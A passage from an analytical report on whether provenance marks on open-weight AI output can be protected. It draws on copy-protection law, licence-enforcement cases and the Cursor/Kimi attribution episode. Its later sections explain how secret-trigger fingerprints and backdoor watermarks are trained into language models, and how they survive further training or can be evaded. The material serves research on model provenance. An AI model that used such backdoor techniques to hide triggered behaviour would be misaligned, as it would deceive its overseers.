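A game publisher can accept that its protection will eventually fail, because by then the game has earned most of its money. But a provenance mark has to work for as long as the content circulates. If someone makes a fake photograph of a politician in 2026 and reposts it before an election in 2030, voters will need the mark as much as the first viewers did, and they will also need a detector that still works.

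Some synthetic content does most of its harm quickly. A false report that a bank has failed may cause a panic within hours, so a mark that platforms can read that day is useful even if people learn to remove it a month later. But courts and historians may have to decide whether a recording is genuine years after someone made it.

A crack for one game also does not usually work on the next, so publishers can try new protection with each release. An open-weight developer can likewise put a stronger watermark in its next model. Most users may switch to that model within a year or so because it is more capable, though the older models remain available.

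## Laws against breaking copy protection and removing copyright notices

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 made breaking copy protection a separate violation from copying the protected work, which is why Denuvo can sue over games it does not own. Section 1202 protects copyright notices and similar information attached to a work, so it is the closest precedent for a ban on removing provenance marks.

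### Locks, tools and exemptions

Section 1201, as set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, treats two kinds of protection differently. An access control, such as DVD encryption, stops people from opening or playing a work without the owner's permission. A copy control limits what they can do with the work once they have access.

| What is protected | Defeating or removing it | Supplying tools for doing so |
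|---|---|---|
| Access control | Banned, with exemptions | Banned |
| Copy control | No separate ban | Banned |
| Copyright information (section 1202) | Banned, with two knowledge requirements | No separate ban |

A tool is illegal if its main purpose is circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or the seller markets it for circumvention. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act or device. Anyone who breaks the law wilfully and for financial gain risks up to five years in prison for a first offence.

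Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions to users whom the ban prevents from making lawful use of particular kinds of work. The exemptions cover only the act of breaking an access control and, under the statute, are no defence to the bans on tools. A film lecturer may therefore be allowed to unlock a DVD for a short clip, but nobody may lawfully sell her a program made for that purpose. The statute also has permanent exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together, each with its own conditions.

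Congress mostly avoided telling manufacturers what to build. Section 1201 does not require a computer or player to respond to any particular copy protection, which is one reason the record companies had to ask manufacturers to adopt the SDMI watermark voluntarily. Congress made an exception for analogue video recorders, requiring new VHS models from 2000 to respond to a specified copy-control signal. In return, broadcasters could not use the signal to stop people recording ordinary free television. A similar rule for AI would suit finished products better than open-weight models.

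Article 6 of the European Union's 2001 Copyright Directive also bans circumvention and the supply of tools for it, but has no three-yearly review. Instead, national governments must step in if rightsholders do not voluntarily allow certain lawful uses, such as some library copying. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice said that national courts should consider whether a protection is proportionate and what people use the challenged device for.

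### Universal v. Reimerdes and its appeal

In January 2000 eight film studios sued three people under the new tool ban for posting DeCSS, the DVD decryption program. Shawn Reimerdes and Roman Kazan settled. Eric Corley, who published the magazine *2600*, went to trial and lost in August. The court barred him from posting the program and from knowingly linking to sites that offered it. To protect ordinary links, the judge held that liability required clear evidence that whoever posted the link knew the program was on the other site, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and linked in order to spread it.

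Corley appealed, arguing that computer code is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that it is, but upheld the order because the law targeted what the program does when run. The court also rejected his argument about fair use, the doctrine that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. It reasoned that fair use had never guaranteed people the ability to copy a work in the best format or by their preferred method.

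Corley did not take the case to the Supreme Court. The order kept DeCSS off his website, but others had long since copied the program, and protesters printed its code on T-shirts. In February 2004, in a trade-secret case, a California appeals court lifted an order against another man who had posted DeCSS, because the information had probably spread too widely to count as a secret.

Norway had no anti-circumvention law until 2005, so prosecutors there charged Jon Johansen, who had helped to create DeCSS, under an older criminal law against breaking into protected data. The Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003 because he had bought the films and was entitled to watch them, and an appeals court agreed that December. The American and Norwegian courts reached opposite results mainly because the American law banned distributing a circumvention tool, while the Norwegian case depended on whether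 Johansen had a right to the data he had opened.

### Printer cartridges, garage doors and web crawlers

Companies soon tried to use section 1201 against competitors. Lexmark put a chip in its toner cartridges so that its printers would reject certain refilled ones. When Static Control sold a replacement chip to refilling companies, Lexmark sued, claiming it bypassed an access control on the printer's software. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2004 because Lexmark's chip didn't stop printer owners from reading that software.

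Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers, lost a similar case the same year against Skylink, which sold a universal remote control. The appeals court held that section 1201 covers only access reasonably connected to the rights that copyright protects, and opening one's own garage had no such connection. In 2010, a different appeals court declined to require this connection in *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about software that played an online game automatically. The law's reach therefore still depends partly on where a company sues.

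Courts are now considering what "access" means in cases about AI training data. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away. Judge Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed that claim. He reasoned that the file no more controls access to a website than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, and that disregarding a request is not circumvention.

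Claims about stronger barriers have had mixed results. A California judge dismissed Google's case against SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results, but let Google try again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that another court accepted that the same Google system might be an access control, because it distinguishes people from automated programs.

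YouTube has produced a similar dispute, since anyone can watch its videos but the site restricts downloading. The AI music company Suno argues that the restriction is only a copy control, which it may lawfully bypass, but the judge let the record companies add a circumvention claim in August (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*, 2026). Udio, a rival music generator, failed to get a similar claim dismissed in April (Whitford, *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain*, 2026). The video company Runway must also face one (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). These early rulings only let the cases continue, and the AI companies may still win.

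A provenance mark is legally weaker than any of these barriers because anyone can still open and copy the picture. By Stein's reasoning, it is more like the sign than a lock. Section 1201 would therefore be unlikely to cover removing the mark unless a company also used it to control access.

### What the ban on tools achieved

The ban worked best against companies that wanted to sell to the general public. In February 2004 a federal court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular DVD-copying software, and the company closed that summer. RealNetworks, a much larger business, tried to sell a DVD-copying program in 2008, but a court stopped it. In 2010 the company agreed to pay the studios $4.5 million and abandon the product. Mainstream electronics companies generally left DVD copying out of their products, partly because of the law and partly because many of them needed the studios'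 licences. The RealNetworks case also involved the licence.

Rightsholders also gained leverage over the services that help people find software. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, once removed the video-downloading program youtube-dl after a takedown request, then restored it and changed its procedures, as GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023) recounts. When the record industry sent notices about Yout, a website that downloads videos, Google removed many of the site's links from its search results. This cut Yout's advertising income significantly, according to Van der Sar's *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025). Yout sued in 2020 to establish that it was legal, lost two years later, and was still waiting for a decision on its appeal in November 2025.

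Nintendo's case against Yuzu, an open-source program that ran Switch games on other devices, is a closer precedent for open-weight models. Nintendo sued the developers in February 2024, and within about a week they agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop work. But other people already had the code and continued developing it under new names. In May, GitHub took down more than 8,000 copies at Nintendo's request, but some successors moved to other sites, so the software was still available after both the developers and GitHub had complied.

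Foreign suppliers were harder to stop. In 2001 the FBI arrested a programmer from the Russian company ElcomSoft in Las Vegas over a program that unlocked e-books, which was legal in Russia. Prosecutors also charged the company. They dropped the case against the programmer in return for his testimony, and in December 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft of wilfully breaking the law. SlySoft, a company in Antigua, sold disc-copying software for more than a decade. It closed in 2016, two years after a local court fined its owner, but the software returned within weeks under a new company name.

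None of this measures how many people the law deterred. Nobody can count the products that companies decided not to build, and films would have leaked with or without the ban. The pattern still suggests that a ban on removing provenance marks would keep removal tools out of well-known photo editors and app stores, but a person who looked for one would probably find it elsewhere.

### Research, repair and accessibility

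The ban has discouraged research as well as piracy. The SDMI researchers withdrew a paper after a threat in 2001. In a later case that affected many more people, Felten and his Princeton colleague J. Alex Halderman found the security problems in Sony BMG's copy-protected CDs about a month before they became public, but did not disclose them while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA. Buyers kept installing the discs' software during that month.

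The following year the Librarian of Congress exempted security testing of such CDs, after Sony BMG had recalled the worst of them. A broader exemption for good-faith security research did not come until 2015. The cryptographer Matthew Green and the engineer Andrew Huang challenged section 1201 as a violation of free speech. An appeals court rejected their general challenge in August 2024, so researchers still depend largely on the exemptions.

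In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias and other safety problems in generative AI. Supporters had argued that researchers who tested the safeguards on commercial models risked legal action. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. A company can close a researcher's account even if copyright law permits the research, so an exemption would not have solved the problem. She acknowledged the value of the research but thought Congress or other agencies were better placed to help.

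Open weights avoid much of this difficulty. A researcher with a copy of a model doesn't need an account, which the developer could close, to test whether the model's watermark survives fine-tuning. But durability tests often weaken a watermark on purpose, so a badly drafted law against removing watermarks could create the obstacle that the Register did not find.

Repair exemptions now cover many devices, including some medical equipment. The 2024 review added commercial food-preparation equipment, after repairers complained about locked ice-cream machines. But independent repairers can still be liable under the bans on tools and services. Weld (2026), in *NC Judge Won't Undo $4M Philips Copyright Verdict*, reports that a judge upheld a $4 million DMCA award against Transtate, an independent company that services medical imaging machines.

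Blind readers have had an exemption since 2003 for e-books whose locks block read-aloud software, but they have had to renew it in every review. In 2010 the Register found too little evidence and recommended letting it lapse, though the Librarian kept it. Renewals became simpler in 2018, but supporters still have to request them. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) notes that the process affects security research, software repair and accessibility. Researchers who want protection for AI testing could apply again, but they would need better evidence that section 1201 is what hinders their work.

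### The two knowledge requirements of section 1202

Section 1202 protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, its author, its owner, the terms for using it, and links to any of these. It prohibits intentionally removing this information, or distributing copies of a work knowing that someone removed the information without authority. To violate the section, a person must also know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal or distribution will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

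Lawyers call the two requirements "double scienter", from the legal term for guilty knowledge. A magazine that deliberately crops out a photographer's name so it can use the picture without paying would probably meet both. A website that loses the metadata when it shrinks uploaded photographs may meet neither.

The photographers Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel had to prove the second requirement in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). CoreLogic made software that estate agents used to share pictures of houses, and the software removed metadata that could identify the photographer. The photographers argued that this made unauthorised copying easier to hide. The federal appeals court for the western states said they had to show that infringement was likely, for instance through an established pattern of conduct, though they did not have to identify a particular future infringement. They had no evidence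 that anyone had relied on the missing metadata to infringe, or that they had ever used metadata to catch an infringer.

CoreLogic won, although within months of the complaint it had changed its software to preserve the metadata. The ruling makes it hard to sue a platform for routinely stripping metadata. A photographer needs evidence that metadata prevents infringement, which it has little chance to do when platforms routinely remove it.

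There are few published figures on how often platforms strip metadata. In 2013 the International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, found that Facebook and Twitter were among the platforms that removed it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to see the notice. One video cannot show how often platforms lose such records, but the result fits the older findings. Platforms have ordinary reasons to remove metadata, including making files smaller and protecting the privacy of users whose photos record their location.

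Article 7 of the European Copyright Directive contains a similar ban with the same two knowledge requirements. In 2016, a Berlin court was stricter than the American judges and ordered Facebook to stop removing the embedded information from a German photographer's pictures.

American plaintiffs can still win large sums when they prove their case. In March 2026 a jury awarded Post University $75,375,114.85 against the company behind Course Hero, a site where students share study materials, according to Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era*. *Jury Orders $75M In Damages For Removal Of University's CMI* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the jury found thousands of violations. Section 1202 allows $2,500 to $25,000 for each, so an award of that size represents about 3,000 violations at the highest rate or 30,000 at the lowest. Similar damages for removing provenance marks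 would be a serious risk for any platform that processes millions of pictures. They could also encourage platforms to keep all metadata, including information that users would rather remove.

### Claims against AI developers

Several publishers and programmers have accused AI companies of removing copyright information from training data or omitting it from model outputs. Judges ruled differently on the first claims. In November 2024, one dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's case against OpenAI because the news sites had not shown they were harmed, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI scores a copyright win in court*. Another judge in the same court let The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI proceed, finding the alleged harm similar to ordinary copyright infringement (Hussain and Prystowsky, 2025, *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc*). But he dismissed its claim that OpenAI had distributed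 the altered articles, and all its claims against Microsoft.

Ziff Davis got further in December 2025, when Stein allowed both its removal and its distribution claims against OpenAI to continue. The complaint alleged that a sample of training data OpenAI had published on GitHub contained hundreds of full articles without their copyright information, and it gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true. OpenAI has since asked for judgment without a trial in the news publishers' cases, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

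The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* had published code under open-source licences that required anyone copying it to include the author's name and the licence. They alleged that Copilot, a coding assistant trained on their code, sometimes reproduced it almost word for word without either. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the output was not identical to the original. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains this requirement.

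The appeals court upheld the dismissal in September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote that the programmers' own allegations described tools that "create new works that never contained that information". Leaving a notice out of a new work differs from removing it from an existing copy. The court did not decide whether GitHub and OpenAI had removed notices while preparing the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument.

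EFF and the technology industry association CCIA had both supported the defendants' position, and Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling for EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. CCIA (2025) had warned that people can remove copyright information by making a meme or altering an image. But CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that the decision does not protect all AI-generated code, since a close resemblance may still be evidence that someone removed a notice from a copy. The month before, a judge also dismissed a 3D artist's removal claim against Meta, with permission to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

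A law modelled on section 1202 would have the same gap as China's ban on removing labels, because it would prohibit removing a mark but not omitting one. It would apply to someone who stripped the mark from a finished picture, but only a separate duty to add marks could cover an operator whose output never had one.

Section 1202 also depends on copyright infringement, which may have nothing to do with deception. The Copyright Office holds that material generated entirely by AI has no copyright, so someone who strips the mark from such a picture and presents it as a news photograph may mislead millions of people without infringing any copyright. The ban on false copyright information has the same limit, because it applies only to people who intend to cause or hide infringement. Section 1202 therefore protects the signed record on a photojournalist's genuine picture more than the mark on a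 synthetic one.

Lawmakers could require a link to deception instead of infringement, as the COPIED Act's sponsors propose. They would still have to decide how much a platform must know to be liable. If the law required proof that the platform expected a particular deception, most automatic stripping would go unpunished, as it did in *Stevens v. CoreLogic*. But if it punished every loss of a mark, people who crop or compress pictures for ordinary reasons could also be liable. California avoids part of this problem by barring large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, without requiring proof that anyone would infringe copyright or be deceived.

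## Enforcing open-source and open-weight licences

An open-source licence lets anyone copy and change a program free of charge, usually on condition that they keep the authors' names and the licence text with it. The developers cannot withhold copies from people who ignore these conditions, so enforcement depends on someone noticing the breach and a court being willing to act on it. A developer who wanted users of an open-weight model to keep its provenance mark would be in the same position.

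### *Jacobsen v. Katzer*

Robert Jacobsen led a group of volunteers who wrote free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company, which sold a competing program, copied some of the group's files into its product but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the reference to the licence. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users met conditions such as keeping the notices and describing their changes.

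Katzer argued that he had at most broken a contract. Someone suing for breach of contract usually has to prove a financial loss, which is difficult for volunteers who give their work away. A copyright owner has stronger remedies, including court orders to stop the copying and, for works registered in time, damages set by statute. The trial judge agreed with Katzer in 2007, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008. It held that the notices were conditions of the permission to copy, so copying without them could infringe copyright. It also recognised that authors who charge nothing still benefit from attribution, for instance by attracting new users and contributors.

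When the case returned to the trial judge, he again refused a preliminary injunction, this time because Jacobsen had not shown evidence of actual harm. The parties settled in February 2010, almost four years after Jacobsen sued. Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on using the files. Jacobsen had established that an attribution term in a free licence has legal force, but the defendant was a business competitor whose name and address he knew.

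### The BusyBox cases

BusyBox is a set of small utilities that many manufacturers put in routers, televisions and other devices running Linux. It is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes the software to offer its source code. BusyBox is easy to recognise because its name and version number normally appear in a device's software.

Two developers of BusyBox sued Monsoon Multimedia, a maker of video equipment, in September 2007, in the first American lawsuit to enforce the GPL. Monsoon settled within weeks, agreeing to publish the code, appoint someone to oversee compliance, notify earlier customers of their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. The developers then sued Verizon over routers that another company had made, and in 2009 they and their allies sued 14 companies together, including the retailer Best Buy. The GPL applies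 to everyone who distributes the software, so the developers could sue a large company with a reputation to protect instead of an obscure supplier.

Most of the companies settled. Westinghouse Digital, a television maker in financial collapse, stopped defending itself. In 2010 the court awarded $90,000 in damages plus legal costs, ordered the company to stop distributing BusyBox, and told it to hand over its remaining infringing televisions.

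Rob Landley, one of the original plaintiffs, later regretted the campaign. He said the lawsuits had added no useful code to BusyBox and had driven companies away from it. He then developed Toybox, a replacement with almost no licence conditions, which Google adopted for Android. An open-weight developer that strictly enforced a marking term could lose users in the same way, since several rivals offer models of similar quality.

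### *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*

In the BusyBox cases, only the copyright owners or people acting for them could sue. Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), an American nonprofit that supports open-source software, is now trying to establish that customers can sue too. In 2018 it bought a Vizio television and found GPL software in it, including Linux. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* reports that Vizio tried and failed six times to supply the source code. SFC sued in October 2021.

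Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains SFC's two arguments. The first is that the GPL is a contract meant to benefit people who buy the product, so a buyer can enforce it without having written any of the code. The second is that a menu on the television offered the source code on request, and an SFC employee accepted the offer through customer support. In February 2026 the judge found that both claims depended on disputed facts and sent them to trial.

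SFC wants the code, not money, and Baker Botts notes that it might struggle to prove a financial loss. The court could instead order Vizio to hand over the code. In December 2025 the judge ruled that version 2 of the GPL does not require Vizio to let owners reinstall modified software on their televisions, which limits what such an order could achieve. SFC replied that it had never claimed a television must keep working after its software is modified, and that it would continue to argue for the scripts used to install the software. heise online's *TV Software* points out a practical problem with the ruling, since owners who cannot install the code a manufacturer supplies have no obvious way to check that the device is running it.

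The court has postponed the trial more than once. Gingrich, SFC's director of compliance, said in the talk *The story of the Vizio lawsuit* that one postponement came two hours before a pre-trial hearing. PPC Land gave the new trial date as 10 August 2026, but SFC lists the case as ongoing and the trial as "late 2026". More than eight years after SFC bought the television, there is still no verdict. Open-source disputes rarely get this far because advocacy groups usually settle them without going to court, as the law firm Proskauer observed when this case began.

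If SFC wins, the people who benefit from a licence term may be able to enforce it even when the developer has no interest in doing so. That could matter for provenance marks, which mainly benefit readers and platforms. A model licence could expressly give readers and platforms the right to sue a company that removed the mark, although they would still have to find out which model the company used.

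### What model licences ask for

Many open-weight models have standard open-source licences, but others have terms that require much more than keeping a notice. Cooley lists limits on how and how much a model may be used, and bans on using a model or its output to develop a competitor.

Meta's licence for recent Llama models requires companies that build products on them to display "Built with Llama" prominently. Anyone who distributes a model created or improved using Llama must put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. A company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama version came out needs separate permission from Meta to use that version. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2.5 is closer to an ordinary open-source licence, but it requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name in their products.

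These terms credit the model's developer but do not require each piece of output to carry a mark, so a reader who sees an article outside the product would not know that Llama or Kimi wrote it. Some licences do address output. For example, Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama forbids presenting the model's output as human-made.

The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow free use but prohibit particular applications, such as surveillance and generating misinformation (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). The RAIL licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international research collaboration released in 2022, also prohibited spreading its text without clearly disclosing that a machine had generated it. This placed a labelling duty on the operator four years before the European one took effect. Licensees also had to pass the restrictions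 on to anyone who received the model from them.

Stable Diffusion's original RAIL licence reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". But the developers had released ordinary files and had no way to control them on someone else's computer.

Use restrictions are also harder to enforce through copyright than the notice requirements in *Jacobsen*. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about automated play in an online game, the appeals court also held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Players who automated their play had broken their contract but not infringed copyright. A rule against passing off AI text as human writing looks more like the game's rule than the notice requirements in *Jacobsen*. A developer would have a better argument with a term that allowed redistribution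 of the weights only with the watermark intact.

### Whether copyright covers weights

A developer can enforce an open-weight licence through copyright only if it owns a copyright in the weights, which is uncertain. American copyright protects original expression by a human author. A training program calculates the weights, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. Developers can reply that people choose the training data, model design and training method, and that these choices shape the weights. But copyright does not protect a method or system, and developers cannot predict the numbers their choices will produce. Compiled software is a weak comparison because a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, while the weights have no human-written version. No American court appears to have settled the question.

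Developers have asserted copyright in weights anyway. In March 2023, after the weights of the first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub took down a program for downloading them. The weights remained easy to find elsewhere. A host can comply with such a notice without deciding whether the copyright exists, so the claim can be useful even if a court would reject it.

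A contract can protect material that copyright does not. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a telephone directory sold on CD-ROM, although it assumed the listings had no copyright. A developer can use a contract in the same way by making people accept its terms before they download the weights, as Meta does for Llama on Hugging Face.

However, a contract binds only those who agree to it. If one user accepts the terms and uploads a copy elsewhere, a stranger who downloads that copy may have agreed to nothing, though copyright would still bind them. Courts also disagree about when federal copyright law overrides a contract about copying. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that it overrode the lyrics site Genius's contract claim against Google. The contract claim against Vizio has survived so far, according to court documents collected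 by Software Freedom Conservancy. A federal judge ruled that copyright law did not displace the claim, and in December 2023 a state judge refused to end the case when Vizio raised the argument again.

The doubt also affects California's rule that a company must revoke the licence of anyone who disables its disclosures, because revocation has little effect on a person who never accepted the licence and may not need one.

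### Licence terms that disappear downstream

Most breaches of model licences never reach a lawyer. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to licence terms as people build on models. They collected licence information for 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for code that used the 9,112 most popular ones. After discarding mere mentions, they were left with 6,999 models used in 136,375 software projects. Some projects used several models, so they compared the model's licence with the project's in 362,424 pairings.

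They judged that 35.5% of these links broke the terms of the model's licence, nearly always because the project used a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictions. Almost no projects kept the machine-learning licences, which include terms written specifically for models.

| Type of licence on the model | Share of links where the project kept that type |
|---|---|
| Permissive, such as MIT or Apache | 91.9% |
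| Strong copyleft, such as the GPL | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning | 0.4% |

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' reading of these licences, which is that a project must include the model's original licence terms even if its own code is under a different licence. When they applied rules from the European Commission's licensing tool to the same links, 3.2% conflicted, compared with 1.1% under an earlier research team's rules. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the gap to the older rules not covering machine-learning licences.

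The study's rules may count too many breaches, though. A typical project contains a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where the licence is shown. The project's author has not necessarily distributed the weights, and may license the code as they like. The study is therefore better evidence that project licences omit the model's restrictions than that a third of the links are illegal. Someone who reads only the project's licence would not learn that the model's licence forbids certain uses.

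Even the mildest licence terms are often not met. In the 2026 follow-up, Jewitt and colleagues looked at models labelled with one of three common permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. They found that 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text, so people further down the chain had no complete licence to pass on. Where a model did have both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of the same group of applications had proper licence files for their own code, so developers have not extended their usual practice for software to models.

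Attribution can disappear on this scale without anyone opposing it. Instructions to preserve a provenance mark would probably be followed no more reliably if they appeared only in a model's documentation. A watermark in the weights is at least copied with the file, even when nobody reads the documentation.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor makes a widely used AI coding tool. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2, which it presented as "frontier-level coding intelligence". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model underneath. A developer discovered the connection within hours because Cursor's network traffic included an identifier containing Kimi's name.

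Cursor soon confirmed the connection. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model was spent on the base, and the rest on Cursor's own training (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). That may explain why Cursor thought of the model as its own, but Kimi's attribution term also covers derivative works.

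The term requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2.5". *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, an unsigned article, puts Cursor's revenue at over $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold. At that revenue, a company relying on the public licence would have had to display the name.

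Cursor may not have been relying on the public licence. Moonshot publicly congratulated the company and said Cursor had obtained the model through the hosting firm Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. A private agreement can replace the public licence's terms, but the contents of this one are unknown. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a missing attribution comes to light than of a breach. No court was involved, and the two companies did not fall out. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, is also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

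Public embarrassment worked quickly here because Cursor is well known and had left the model's name where an outsider could see it. That developer would have found nothing in a service that used a different internal name.

### Fingerprints

A developer can prepare for that situation by training its model to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions. These question-and-answer pairs are called fingerprints. If a company's service gives the same answers, it is probably running the developer's model or a descendant of it. The developer needs only ordinary access to the service to run this test.

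*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) tried to fit as many fingerprints as possible into one model. Earlier methods often paired a question with a random word, which is hard for a model to learn without damaging its other abilities. The paper's method chooses a sensible but uncommon answer instead. For example, the model might learn to answer "What is the official language of Germany?" with "Deutsch" instead of "German".

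To find such an answer, the program ranks the possible next tokens by probability and sets aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability. It then picks at random from the next three. The original model gave these answers an average probability of 1.4%. During training, the program repeatedly pulls the weights back towards their original values and mixes in ordinary text from the original model, so that the model's other behaviour changes little.

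Nasery and colleagues used this method to put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, with little loss on standard tests. They then gave fingerprinted models ordinary instruction tuning and checked how many of the secret answers remained the model's first choice. Some disappeared, but more survived than with either of the two earlier designs they tested.

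The developer does not need every fingerprint to survive. Suppose it asks *M* secret questions and claims the model as its own if more than *m* answers match. If the program chose each answer from *k* candidates, the chance of wrongly accusing an unrelated model is at most

exp[−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²]

With 100 questions, three candidate answers for each and a threshold of 60 matches, the probability of reaching the threshold by chance is less than one in a million. Up to 39 of the 100 fingerprints could fail and the developer would still have its proof.

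The large supply matters because a fingerprint may work only once. To convince a court or the public, the developer has to reveal the question and its answer, and other companies can then stop their services from giving that answer. At 100 questions per accusation, 24,576 fingerprints would be enough for about 245 accusations. A developer that supplies its model privately to several hosts can also give each host a different set, like the marks on awards screeners, and learn which host passed on a copy. This does not work for a public release, because everyone gets the same fingerprints.

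### Which model, and which text

Fingerprints identify the model behind a service but leave no trace in its ordinary output. *Mark Your LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats identifying a deployed model and tracing a text to the model that wrote it as separate problems. A developer who suspects a licence breach wants to know which model a company is running, while someone who finds a harmful article wants to know which model wrote it.

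They compared backdoor watermarks with distilled output watermarks, the kind that Gu and colleagues trained into a model's weights. A backdoor watermark acts as a fingerprint by making the model give a set response whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. It can be used to answer only the question about the model, whereas a distilled watermark can in principle be used to answer both questions.

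The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with a distilled red-green watermark after several kinds of further training. "Clear" means that chance would produce the result less than once in 1,000 times, "weak" means between once in 1,000 and once in 20, and "none" means more often than once in 20.

| Further training | Which model? Backdoor | Which model? Distilled watermark | Which text? Distilled watermark |
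|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Instruction tuning, low-rank | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Instruction tuning, all weights | Clear | Clear | Weak |
| More general training, low-rank | Clear | Clear | Weak |
| More general training, all weights | Clear | None | None |

The backdoor remained clear throughout and did less harm to the model's abilities. The distilled watermark often still identified the model after it had become too faint to show that a single text came from it. An investigator testing a service can request as much output as needed and combine the evidence, whereas a newspaper with one suspicious article cannot. If passages have an average *z*-score of 1, a single passage is weak evidence, but 100 independent passages have a combined *z*-score of 10, because the combined score grows with the square root of the number of passages.

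## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Provenance marks on open-weight output serve a similar purpose to forensic marks, but like DRM, they depend on software that someone else controls. Comparing the older cases helps show which similarity matters more.

### Thirteen measures compared

For a lock, the last column shows the time until the public could bypass it or its sellers abandoned it. For a mark or notice, the column shows how long it stayed in place or kept supplying evidence, so the two kinds of figure are not strictly comparable.

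| Measure | Who controlled the device or program | Did they want it? | Could one failure affect all copies? | What backed it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption (CSS) | Player makers and PC owners | No | Yes | Licence and law | About two and a half years |
| DVD region codes | Player makers, then shops that altered players | No | No, one player at a time | Licence | Studios were fighting multi-region players by 2000 |
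| Blu-ray and HD DVD encryption (AACS) | Player makers and PC owners | No | Yes, until new discs changed the keys | Licence and law | Less than a year, then about a week for the next key |
| SDMI's second-phase watermark | Player makers and owners | No | Yes | Voluntary specification | Never in use |
| Cinavia | Player makers | No | Yes, through a removal tool | AACS licence | About 18 months |
| Sony BMG's XCP discs | PC owners | No | Yes | Licence terms and law | Seven months |
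| DRM on music downloads | PC owners | No | Yes, and CDs had no lock | Shops' contracts and law | About six years at Apple |
| Denuvo | PC owners | No | Usually only within one game | Law | From release day to more than a year |
| Screener marks | The studio | Yes | No | Signed agreements | Traced leaks in 2004 and 2015 |
| Buyer marks in e-books | The shop | Yes | No | The shop's records | In use since 2012, effect unmeasured |
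| Printer dots | Printer makers | Yes, to avoid regulation | Only in part | Voluntary agreement | More than 30 years |
| Notices in permissive model licences | Whoever reuses the model | Little reason to | No | Licence | Often gone by the next product |
| Stable Diffusion's watermark | Whoever runs the model | Little reason to | Yes, unmarked versions spread | No EU marking duty until August 2026 | Missing from many services within three years |

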